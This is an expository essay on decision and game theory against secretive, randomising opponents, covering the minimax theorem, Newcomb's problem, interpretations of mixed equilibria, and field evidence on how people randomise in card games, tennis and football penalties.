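# Decision theory against opponents who randomise and keep secrets

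## Mixed strategies and what an opponent can know about you

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. The two fields overlap whenever one agent tries to predict another that has reason to avoid prediction. The second agent can act at random to be less predictable, and it can keep some of what it knows secret. How much either helps depends on what the opponent can find out and how far the two sides' interests conflict.

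### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Karlin and Peres open the chapter on two-person zero-sum games in their textbook *Game Theory, Alive* with a betting game called Pick a Hand. One player, Hider, has two gold coins. Behind his back, he puts either one coin in his left hand or both in his right. The other player, Chooser, names a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The numbers below are the coins Chooser wins from Hider.

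| | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser: left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser: right | 0 | 2 |

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In Pick a Hand, if both players go left, Chooser's payoff is 1 and Hider's is −1. One player's gain always equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If a third party instead supplied the coins and paid both players whatever Chooser found, each player would receive the number in the table. This would be a common-interest game, in which all players get the same payoff from every outcome. Many situations fall between the two.

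When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne (2004) bases these payoffs on how a player ranks gambles, so they can differ from amounts of money. A player prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected payoff is higher. For example, someone who assigns 10 to the best of three outcomes, 9 to the middle one and 0 to the worst will take the middle one for certain over any gamble between the other two that offers the best with a probability below 9/10. The framework can therefore represent very cautious people.

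The assumption that people maximise expected payoffs does not fit everyone's choices. Many experimental subjects prefer a certain $2 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million. No assignment of payoffs fits both preferences, because the second choice only changes an 89% chance of $2 million, which both options in the first choice share, to an 89% chance of nothing. The sums were hypothetical, and Osborne reports few such violations at stakes small enough for researchers to pay. He keeps the assumption, as most game theorists do.

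A mixed strategy is a plan that assigns a probability to each available action. Chooser might decide to roll a die and go left on 1 to 4 and right on 5 or 6. Her mixed strategy is "left with probability 2/3". If the die shows a 5 and she goes right, "right" is her draw, the action the random device picked on that occasion. A plan that gives one action probability 1 is a pure strategy.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy or belief. Suppose Chooser thinks that Hider uses his left hand with probability y. Going left earns her y coins on average, and going right earns her 2(1 − y). Left is better if y is above 2/3, right is better if y is below 2/3, and the two are equally good if y is exactly 2/3. Osborne shows why the same pattern holds in every game with two players and two actions each. The expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average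 of the payoffs of the pure actions, so either one action earns more than the mixture, or both actions and every mixture of them earn the same. A true mixture is therefore never the only best response.

In a Nash equilibrium (Nash, 1950), each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Pick a Hand has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If Hider always loads the left hand, Chooser should go left. Hider then does better to load the right, so Chooser should go right, which gives Hider a reason to switch back to the left. In the only equilibrium, each player goes left with probability 2/3. The common-interest version has three equilibria: both players go left and get 1 each, both go right and get 2 each, or both go left with probability 2/3 and get an average of 2/3 each. Both players would prefer the second, but all three are stable in Nash's sense.

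### The minimax theorem

Chooser may have no idea how Hider will play and want a guarantee. She then needs a maxmin strategy (more often spelled maximin), which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define in *Maxmin Strategies* as the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, assuming the other players do whatever harms her most. If she goes left with probability x, she wins x on average when Hider loads the left hand and 2(1 − x) when he loads the right. Her worst case is the smaller of these numbers, which rises until x reaches 2/3 and then falls. Her maximin strategy is therefore x = 2/3, which guarantees her an average of 2/3 of a coin per game. By the same calculation, Hider can hold his average loss to 2/3 of a coin, whatever she does, if he loads the left hand with probability 2/3.

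What she can guarantee and what he can hold her to are the same number. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is so in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. Write A for the payoff table, x and y for the two players' lists of probabilities, and xᵀAy for the expected payoff that results. Then there is a number V, the value of the game, with

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = V = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

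On the left-hand side, Chooser fixes her probabilities and Hider replies knowing them. On the right-hand side, the order is reversed. Since the two sides are equal, it makes no difference who reveals their probabilities first. Chooser has a strategy that secures V even if Hider knows its exact probabilities.

Pick a Hand shows this. Suppose Hider learns that Chooser goes left with probability 2/3. He loses 2/3 × 1 on average if he loads the left hand and 1/3 × 2 if he loads the right. Both equal 2/3, so knowing her probabilities doesn't help him. If she tossed a fair coin instead, he could load the left hand every time and cut his average loss to 1/2. Chooser therefore needs to keep her probabilities secret only if they are not optimal.

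The guarantee covers only the average over draws, so Chooser may well get nothing on any one occasion. The maximin strategy also doesn't exploit the opponent's mistakes. If Hider loads his right hand every time, it still earns 2/3, where a best response would earn 2. Without the condition of finitely many actions, the guarantee can fail. *Game Theory, Alive* has an exercise in which two players each name a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins a dollar, except that a player who names exactly 1 pays the dollar to anyone who named less. Because there is always a slightly higher number below 1 to name, the game has no equilibrium, and neither player can guarantee anything better than losing the dollar.

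The theorem does not apply outside zero-sum games, and *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) offers no hope of pinpointing the expected outcome there in the same way. In the common-interest version of Pick a Hand, Chooser can still secure 2/3 by mixing, but this protects her against a Hider who wants her to find nothing, and here Hider shares her interests. If Hider tells her "right", both get 2.

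### Private information

So far both players have known everything about the game except each other's choices. A player has private information when she knows something the other does not, such as a card in her hand. In the usual model, which Harsanyi introduced in 1967, each player has a "type", which describes everything she privately knows, and assigns probabilities to the other players' types. A strategy specifies an action, or a mixture of actions, for each type the player might be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player plays a best response to the other players' strategies, given its beliefs about their types.

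*Game Theory, Alive* gives a small zero-sum example in which a fair coin decides which of two payoff tables applies. The numbers in the tables are what the column player pays the row player.

| | Heads: left | Heads: right | Tails: left | Tails: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Row: down | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If neither player knows how the coin fell, they are in effect playing the average of the two tables, and the value is 5. If only the row player sees the coin, up is better for her after heads and down is better after tails, whatever the column player does. She can follow that rule safely if the two move at the same time. Her expected payoff is then (8 + 4)/2 = 6 if he plays left and (2 + 10)/2 = 6 if he plays right. This is a Bayesian equilibrium, and her private information has raised her expected payoff by 1.

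If she must move first, in full view, the same rule works badly because her move reveals how the coin fell. When she plays up, the column player infers heads and answers right, so she gets 2. When she plays down, he infers tails and answers left, so she gets 4. Her average drops to 3, below the 5 she got when she knew nothing. Any use she makes of the secret loses more by revealing it than it gains, so the best she can do is play down whatever the coin showed, which brings her average back to 5.

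### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

So far the players' choices have been independent of each other. Decision theorists have also extensively studied cases where they are not, because one party has predicted the other. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

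| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a 1972 letter by Stalnaker and to Gibbard and Harper, who developed it in print in 1978. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both.

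Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Jeffrey set out in 1965, is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, using the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs that act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the million is not there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows standard EDT therefore takes one box.

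Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and holds that an agent should choose the output that does best wherever that function is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's function, so she regards the prediction as depending on her decision and takes one box. The dependence is like that between two working calculators, which must agree on a sum. Unlike a follower of EDT, she ignores correlations that do not arise from a copy or a model of her own reasoning.

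People who take one box end up richer, and many philosophers count this against causal decision theory (CDT). Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even someone who gets the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some add that it would be rational to develop a disposition to take one box beforehand, although the act itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the set-up is unfair, because the predictor responds only to which act she expects, regardless of how the agent arrives at it.

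### What there is to hide

An agent facing an opponent may want to hide its private information, the probabilities in its mixed strategy, or the action it draws from that strategy. Hiding any of these can be called "secrecy", so they are easy to confuse, but the effects are quite different.

Private information is a fact about the world, such as how the coin fell in the two-table game. It exists before the agent decides anything, and the agent's actions can leak it. The probabilities in a mixed strategy are part of the agent's plan, and an opponent who watches long enough can estimate them. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, an agent with a maximin strategy can publish them without lowering its guaranteed expected payoff.

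The minimax theorem's guarantee holds only if the opponent can't see the result of a player's draw before moving. If Hider sees which hand Chooser's die has picked before he places the coins, he loads the other hand, and she gets nothing instead of an average of 2/3 of a coin. If instead Chooser can see which hand he has loaded, and he keeps to his mixture, she takes 4/3 of a coin on average (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2). Once he knows that she can see, he does best to put a single coin in his left hand every time and lose 1.

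Newcomb's predictor has information of this last kind. She predicts the act itself with 99% accuracy, whereas knowing only the odds would make her right half the time against an agent who decided by tossing a fair coin. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that if the agent is not deterministic, the link between prediction and act weakens but does not vanish.

Cases differ in what the opponent can see. In matching pennies, a game of guessing heads or tails, a player can announce that the odds are even so long as the coin stays covered. A poker player can likewise reveal how often he bluffs, provided that nobody sees his cards. Airport police can commit to a patrol plan and let attackers learn its odds before they respond, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game, while keeping the day's schedule secret. Before D-Day, the Allies mainly had to protect a fact, where and when they would land. A computer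 program may be able to hide the least. An opponent who can run its code can learn its probabilities, and one who can also reproduce its random numbers can learn its draw.

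## Matching pennies: what it means for an opponent to randomise

In matching pennies, two players each hide a penny, heads up or tails up, and then show them. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. In the table below, Up and Left stand for heads, Down and Right stand for tails, and Row's payoff comes first in each cell. In the ordinary game, k is 1.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
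|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | k, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

When k is 1, the payoffs in each cell add up to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing any best response. When k is larger, Row gets extra for a match on heads but the opponent loses nothing extra, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### The indifference calculation

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better to turn the coin over. Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, prove that mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium of a finite game exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the others' strategies. If one of those actions earned less than another, the player could gain by moving probability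 away from it. So in equilibrium Up and Down must earn Row the same amount, and Left and Right must earn Column the same amount:

Row: kq = 1 − q, so q = 1/(k + 1).

Column: 1 − p = p, so p = 1/2.

In the ordinary game both players show heads half the time. If k is 9, Row's prize for matching on heads is nine times as large. Column then plays Left with probability 1/10, but Row still plays Up half the time, because her odds have to leave Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed. In Pick a Hand, Hider paid the larger prize himself, so it affected Chooser's odds as well.

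Equilibrium odds also stay the same when both players' stakes rise together, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both sides of each equation by ten. According to *Third Down with a Yard to Go*, Dixit and Skeath argue that this seems counter-intuitive for strictly competitive games and challenges expected utility theory. The paper traces the result to one assumption, the reduction axiom, under which people care only about the overall odds of each prize, not how many stages of chance lead to it. Without that axiom, the odds can depend on the stakes. This doesn't happen if one instead drops the better-known independence axiom, under which mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which of the two a person prefers.

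### Why use exactly those odds?

Suppose k is 9 and Row believes that Column plays Left with probability 1/10. Up earns her 9 × 1/10 = 0.9 on average, and Down earns her 1 × 9/10 = 0.9. Every mixture of the two also earns 0.9, so she loses nothing by playing Up three times in four, or every time. Yet the theory requires her to play Up exactly half the time.

The difficulty is general, because a true mixture is never the only best response. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, connects this with the value of information. Someone who strictly prefers a coin toss to choosing an action outright prefers to know less about her own action than she could, but under standard theory an agent should never pay to avoid free information.

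Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, states the puzzle most exactly. An option is ratifiable, or self-ratifying, if it still looks at least as good as any other once the agent knows she will take it. Suppose Row knows she will play Up with probability 3/4, and thinks Column has worked this out. Then she expects him to play Right every time, and against Right she would do better with Down. So 3/4 is not self-ratifying, and the same reasoning eliminates every probability except 1/2. If she knows she will play Up with probability 1/2, and expects the equilibrium reply, every other strategy looks just as good. Gibbard therefore calls the equilibrium strategy uniquely but weakly self-ratifying.

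Gibbard was replying to McClennen, who accepted the standard solution for zero-sum games but denied that expected utility reasoning could support it. McClennen concluded that games against rational agents need a different kind of rationality from choices against nature. Gibbard disagrees. He thinks the puzzle arises whenever an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice can't affect, and he gives the example of a smoker whose recklessness is evidence about her genes. In a game, Row's strategy is evidence of what Column expects her to do.

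Row has reason to suppose that Column has worked out Row's strategy if we make the usual background assumption about what the players know. McClennen (2011) describes it in *Rational choice in the context of ideal games*, a chapter that goes back to a 1989 conference talk. On this assumption, the players' rationality, available strategies and preferences are all common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. No player can then have a conclusive reason to act that the others can't discover. If Row has a conclusive reason to play Up, Column can work that out too.

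This assumption is easy to misuse. Gibbard compares it to a prize-winner who is owed $58 and $67 and gets the money only if she marks the right total on a multiple-choice test. She is reliable at arithmetic, so she can accept that if she is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be silly to mark $130 because she wants the extra $5. Similarly, Row can accept that if she is going to choose Up, then Column expects Up, but she can't conclude that he would have expected whatever she might choose. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both reasoned that way, both would go straight on, each convinced that the other had foreseen it and would swerve. The argument against pure strategies needs only the claim that Column expects the choice Row is actually going to make. If Up were the rational choice, Column would expect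 it and play Right, which would make Up a bad choice, so Up isn't the rational choice.

That argument rules out the alternatives but gives Row no positive reason to prefer a probability of one half. Game theorists have offered several explanations of where such a reason might come from, or why she doesn't need one.

### Mixing as concealment

Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that a player mixes to conceal what she is going to do. In the ordinary game, this gives Row a clear reason to play heads and tails with equal probability. That is her maximin strategy, so, as in Pick a Hand, her expected payoff is no lower if Column discovers it.

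Row no longer has this reason if she is sure that Column has discovered nothing and is mixing evenly himself. It also doesn't lead her to the equilibrium odds when k is 9. The strategy with the best guarantee is then to play Up with probability 1/10, which earns her 9 × 1/10 = 0.9 if Column plays Left and 9/10 × 1 = 0.9 if he plays Right. She can therefore secure 0.9 whatever he does, which is also what she expects to get in equilibrium. The equilibrium mixture of half and half earns her only 0.5 if Column always plays Right, so a cautious Row has good reason to abandon it.

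Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this kind of equilibrium captures why people randomise. They suggest that a child playing matching pennies is usually guessing what the other child will do or trying to mislead her. A tax authority does audit at random, but it wants taxpayers to know how often, and it isn't indifferent between auditing many of them and auditing few.

One could instead give up expected utility. Suppose Row considers every probability of Left from 0 to 1 possible, and ranks her options by their lowest expected payoff over that range. In the ordinary game, that payoff is 1/2 for a fair coin and 0 for either pure action, so she strictly prefers the coin. Zollman identifies a problem with rules of this kind. Once the coin has landed heads, Row knows that she will play Up, so her worst case is 0 again and she would like to toss the coin a second time. Under expected utility she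 never has this regret, because she was indifferent between the actions to begin with.

### Purification: small private differences

In 1973 Harsanyi proposed that a player can look random without randomising. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, credits him as the first to break away from explicit randomisation. Harsanyi added to each player's payoffs a small random disturbance known only to that player. In this construction, which game theorists call purification, the disturbed game has pure-strategy equilibria that correspond to the mixed equilibria of the original game.

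For example, suppose that in the game with k = 9, Row has a slight private taste for showing heads, which adds a to her payoff whenever she plays Up. Column has a similar taste, which adds b to his payoff whenever he plays Left. Each amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and each player knows only his or her own. Row now plays Up if 9q + a > 1 − q, or a > 1 − 10q. Column plays Left if 1 − p + b > p, or b > 2p − 1.

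In equilibrium, p and q must be the probabilities that these rules produce. Solving the two conditions gives a cut-off of about −0.008 for Row and about 0.08 for Column. So Row plays Up unless she dislikes heads by more than 0.008, which happens 54% of the time. Column plays Left only if he likes heads by more than 0.08, which happens about 10.1% of the time. If the tastes are ten times smaller, these probabilities become 50.4% and 10.0%. As the tastes shrink towards zero, the probabilities approach the 1/2 and 1/10 of the original equilibrium.

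This deals with the puzzle about exact odds. Except when her taste falls exactly on the cut-off, Row has one best action and takes it, without aiming at 50% or any other figure. The odds describe how her choice looks to Column, who doesn't know her taste.

Osborne and Rubinstein raise three objections to a closely related account, in which players base their actions on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs. First, people usually give reasons for what they do, so it is hard to believe that their deliberate choices depend on irrelevant facts. Second, the behaviour is fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can change how often he takes each action and make everyone else's expectations wrong. Third, economists who use mixed equilibria rarely say which private facts the players are supposed to be acting on. Harsanyi's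 version avoids the first objection, since his private facts do affect payoffs, if only slightly. The other two still apply. For example, if Row's taste for heads grows and Column doesn't hear of it, his beliefs about her will be wrong.

Purification also means that Row must hide her taste, a, rather than the result of a coin toss. If Column learns a, he knows her action for certain.

The odds can also describe a population. In a reading that Osborne and Rubinstein present, each pair of players is drawn at random from two large groups. Each individual may always make the same choice, as long as half the people in Row's position show heads and a tenth of those in Column's position do. This reading would apply even to animals or flowers. It doesn't explain what keeps the proportions at those levels, which would require an account of the evolutionary forces.

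### Mixed strategies as beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger developed the view that the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium are each player's beliefs about the other's action. Aumann writes that in matching pennies, each player knows what he himself will do but gives probability 1/2 to each of the other's actions. He also knows that the other player assigns the same probabilities to his actions.

Gibbard reaches a similar picture by questioning the original puzzle's assumption that a player's situation and rationality together determine her strategy. A correct theory of rationality may well allow more than one choice. In his example, Dick and Jane play a zero-sum game. Dick knows that Jane is rational and what rationality permits her, but he may still not know what she will do, or even what probabilities she will use. On Jane's side, the equilibrium requires only that Dick have the right probabilities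 for her actions. Neither player needs to be able to randomise. Jane may simply be the type who plays heads, provided that Dick can't tell.

The odd result for k = 9 now makes sense. The figure 1/2 is Column's belief about Row, not an instruction to her. It depends on Column's payoffs because it has to leave Column indifferent. The figure 1/10 is Row's belief about Column. Raising Row's prize for matching on heads lowers the probability of Left that leaves her indifferent.

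The drawback is that the theory predicts very little about what anyone will do. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it predicts only that each player takes an action that is a best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, both actions are best responses. Gibbard accepts this and considers it a virtue, since nothing then forces Jane to choose one particular mixture of two actions that she finds equally good. He admits that he can't develop the idea into a fully satisfactory theory.

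### A chance of being found out

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine the idea that players randomise to conceal their choices with Harsanyi's idea that players differ in some private way. They give each player a type, the probability he assigns to his opponent discovering his mixed strategy.

A small calculation for the ordinary game shows why this helps. Suppose Row thinks that Column will discover her odds with probability t and otherwise plays Left half the time. If he discovers nothing, she wins half the time whatever she does. If he discovers that she plays Up with probability p, he picks the side that suits him, and she wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Her overall chance of winning is

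(1 − t) × 1/2 + t × (the smaller of p and 1 − p).

For any t above zero, this is highest only at p = 1/2, so even a one-in-a-million risk of discovery makes her strictly prefer even odds.

If Column's odds are slightly off 50–50, Row's best strategy depends on t, the probability he assigns to being discovered. If t is 10%, Row still does best to mix evenly as long as Column plays Left between 4/9 and 5/9 of the time. If t is 1%, that range narrows to between about 49.5% and 50.5%. So if Column plays Left 52% of the time, a Row who sees a 10% risk tosses a coin, while one who sees a 1% risk shows heads every time. Column doesn't know which Row he is facing, so he doesn't know whether Row tossed a coin or, if he did, how it landed.

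Reny and Robson prove that equilibria of a game with such types can approximate almost any well-behaved mixed equilibrium of a two-player game, with almost every type strictly preferring what it does. They interpret an equilibrium mixed strategy as partly deliberate randomisation and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. Deliberate randomisation occurs whenever the equilibrium actions include a cycle of best replies, as in matching pennies, where the best reply to Left is Up, to Up is Right, to Right is Down, and to Down is Left.

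Of these accounts, theirs gives Row the best reason to actually toss a coin, provided that an opponent who discovers her strategy learns only her odds and not how the coin landed.

### Whether a player needs equilibrium at all

All the accounts so far assume equilibrium and explain what it means. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, questioned whether a player has any use for it. They start from the Bayesian view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and that a rational person can assign one to anything, including an opponent's move. On their account, a player should maximise her expected payoff given her beliefs about what her opponent will do. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) explains that, on their position, the norms of Bayesian rationality don't specify how she should arrive at those beliefs.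 It is an empirical question whether the other players are rational or think that she is.

This makes much of game theory's usual classification unimportant. Kadane and Larkey think it hardly matters to a player whether a game is zero-sum or how many people are in it. It matters much more whether she plays once or repeatedly, presumably because repetition lets her learn about the opponent.

Harsanyi answered in the same issue of *Management Science*, in a comment also called *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He objected that Kadane and Larkey throw away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Row shouldn't treat Column like the weather, because Column is thinking about her. Harsanyi added that even where players don't expect complete rationality from each other, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

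He is right that this information counts for something, but in matching pennies it counts for less than his reply suggests. Row can play Up because she expects Left. She can expect Left because she thinks Column expects Down, and she can think he expects Down because she thinks he believes she expects Right. She would expect Right if she thought he expected Up, and the chain starts again. Throughout the chain, both players are rational and take each other to be rational, and the same reasoning would support any of the four actions. Game theorists call actions justified this way rationalizable. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, finds rationalizable strategies more plausible than equilibria and points out that they require less common knowledge. If Row can rely only on mutual rationality, she may hold any belief about Column's coin.

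### Correlated equilibrium and the common prior

Aumann set out to show that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view, given one further assumption. The equilibrium he obtained, called correlated equilibrium, is more general than Nash's. Chance picks a combination of actions and privately suggests to each player their part in it, and no player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. Mixed strategies are the special case in which the suggestions are independent.

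Aumann illustrates this with chicken. Row's payoff again comes first.

| | Column: swerve | Column: go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row: swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row: go straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The Nash equilibria have payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and, with mixing, about 4.67 each. Suppose a random device picks one of the three cells without a crash, with equal probability, and shows each driver only his or her own action. If Row is told "go straight", she knows Column will swerve, and obeying gives her 7 instead of 6. If she is told "swerve", Column is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while going straight would give her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. She obeys either way, and so does he. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than in the mixed equilibrium, because the drivers never crash.

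Aumann's theorem needs no device that suggests actions to the players. He describes the world by a set of possible states, each of which specifies everything the players might be uncertain about, including what every player does. The players start with the same probabilities over these states, which is the common prior assumption. Each then learns something different and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. If they do this in every state, the resulting pattern of actions is a correlated equilibrium. To see why, suppose Row plays Up. Whatever she has learned, no other action has a higher expected payoff. So no other action would do better on average over all the occasions when she plays Up, which is what correlated equilibrium requires.

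Aumann holds that Row conditions on the information that leads her to her choice. He denies that she treats the choice itself as evidence about Column's, though it may look that way.

In matching pennies with k = 9 the theorem fixes her belief completely. Write UL for the probability that Row plays Up and Column plays Left, and so on for the other three cells. Row is content with Up only if 9 × UL is at least UR, and with Down only if DR is at least 9 × DL. Column is content with Left only if DL is at least UL, and with Right only if UR is at least DR. Put in a row, these conditions say

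9 × UL ≥ UR ≥ DR ≥ 9 × DL ≥ 9 × UL.

The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. UL and DL must each be 1/20, and UR and DR each 9/20. Whichever action Row takes, she gives Left a probability of 1/10, as in the Nash equilibrium. With k = 1, the same steps give a probability of 1/4 for every cell and a belief of 1/2. This agrees with Aumann's general result for two-player zero-sum games, where correlation adds nothing beyond combinations of the players' optimal strategies.

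Aumann's argument depends heavily on the common prior. He argues that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Tastes can simply differ, he says, whereas we criticise people who let their wishes influence their estimates of what is likely. Someone who thinks reasonable people can start from different probabilities will not accept this defence.

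Aumann gives an example of what can happen without the assumption. Two players can each secure a modest result by playing safe, with Row winning 1 from Column, or they can play a version of matching pennies for stakes of 9. If each believes that he or she will win that version two times out of three, each expects to gain 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. Both are then maximising expected payoff, even though one player's gain is the other's loss. Aumann objects that Kadane and Larkey overlook how a rational player must consider the other players' reasoning about him, and so leave game theorists to rely on psychology to learn what players will think.

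The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose k is 9 and Row knows that Column has played Left in 30 of his last 100 games against people in her position. If she thinks the record is a good guide, Kadane and Larkey would let her believe that he will play Left about 30% of the time. Up then earns her 2.7 on average and Down earns 0.7, so she should play Up every time. Harsanyi would have her start from a probability of 1/10, which fits two players who are rational and expect each other to be. If Column turns out to be less than rational, Harsanyi would have her treat the theory as a guide to reasonable expectations. Aumann's theorem also gives 1/10, but only on its assumptions, under which Left should have come up about 10 times in 100. A record of 30 is good evidence that those assumptions don't hold for Column, and if they don't, Row does better to go by the record.

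## How well people and language models randomise

To mix as equilibrium theory prescribes, a player must choose her actions in the right proportions and make each choice independently of earlier ones. Someone who alternates heads and tails in matching pennies gets the proportions right, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every later round.

### O'Neill's card game

*Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987) reports an experiment in which the equilibrium probabilities don't depend on how much the subjects value money. Two players each pick an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. The first player wins if both pick the Joker or if they pick different number cards. Otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the Joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, so the first player wins 40% of the time.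 Twenty-five pairs of subjects each played 105 games for a nickel a game.

On average, the choices and wins were almost exactly as predicted, but individual subjects matched the predictions much less closely. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders list how often each of the 50 subjects picked the Joker. The average is 39%, but individuals range from 16% to 72%. Someone who used the equilibrium odds for 105 games would have a 95% chance of picking it between about 31% and 49% of the time. Some subjects picked the Joker far too often and others far too rarely, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

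Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong evidence that the subjects' choices also depended on earlier choices. Several subjects responded to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal infer that the subjects didn't believe they were facing equilibrium play. If so, they were acting on their own beliefs about the opponent, much as Kadane and Larkey recommend. The subjects didn't get closer to equilibrium as they gained experience.

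Walker and Wooders tested each subject's sequence of choices for independence, and 15 of the 50 subjects failed at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three failures. Thirteen of those 15 subjects switched too often between the Joker and the other cards. Psychologists have found the same habit in many experiments where they ask people to make up random sequences.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

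O'Neill's subjects had little practice and very little money at stake. Walker and Wooders therefore looked at professional tennis players, who have experience and strong incentives. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way or the other in anticipation. The numbers below are the server's chances of winning the point. Walker and Wooders made them up to resemble their data.

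| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve to the right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In equilibrium, the receiver leans left two times in three, and the server then wins 65% of points whichever way he serves. In a real match, nobody can observe the receiver's lean or the four probabilities, so Walker and Wooders couldn't calculate the right odds, but they could check whether servers won equally often serving left and serving right. This tests the receiver, because only his odds can make the server's two options equally good.

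They took 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches and divided them into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court. Only one group, Sampras serving to Agassi from one side in 1995, showed a difference in win rates significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two on average. Over all 40 groups, the data were consistent with equal win rates (p = 0.85). However, the test was only moderately powerful. If the receivers in the example had leaned each way half the time, it would have had a 58% chance of detecting the mistake.

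The servers did less well on independence. Across all the groups, Walker and Wooders reject it (p = 0.001) because players changed direction too often. The departure from independence was still much smaller than in O'Neill's data.

Two studies of football penalties also found play close to equilibrium. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) examined 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues, and Palacios-Huerta (2003) examined 1,417. Palacios-Huerta rejected equal chances of scoring on each side for only two of 22 kickers, and found that players' choices were independent from one kick to the next. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, point out that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, which weakens this evidence because the right odds depend on both players. Chiappori and colleagues dealt with this by testing predictions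 that hold for any combination of players, for example that kickers aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, had junior footballers take repeated penalties against the same opponents, and his results are also consistent with the theory.

It is less clear whether this skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley couldn't replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data didn't support it.

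### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues repeated the tennis study with 465,262 serves that the Hawk-Eye camera system had tracked between 2005 and 2009. Their test of equal win rates has a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. At the 5% level, one of the 10,000 runs rejected equal win rates for men's first serves, and 45% of the runs did for women's first serves. The same test rejected equal win rates every time when applied to O'Neill's 5,250 choices.

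The differences among the women were small in absolute terms. From one side of the court, women won 57.9% of points on first serves to the left and 56.6% on those to the right, compared with 65.0% and 64.7% for men. The deviation came from matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half of the women in the data. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that leaning the wrong way too often hurts a receiver more against the faster men's serve, which gives men more reason to learn the right odds.

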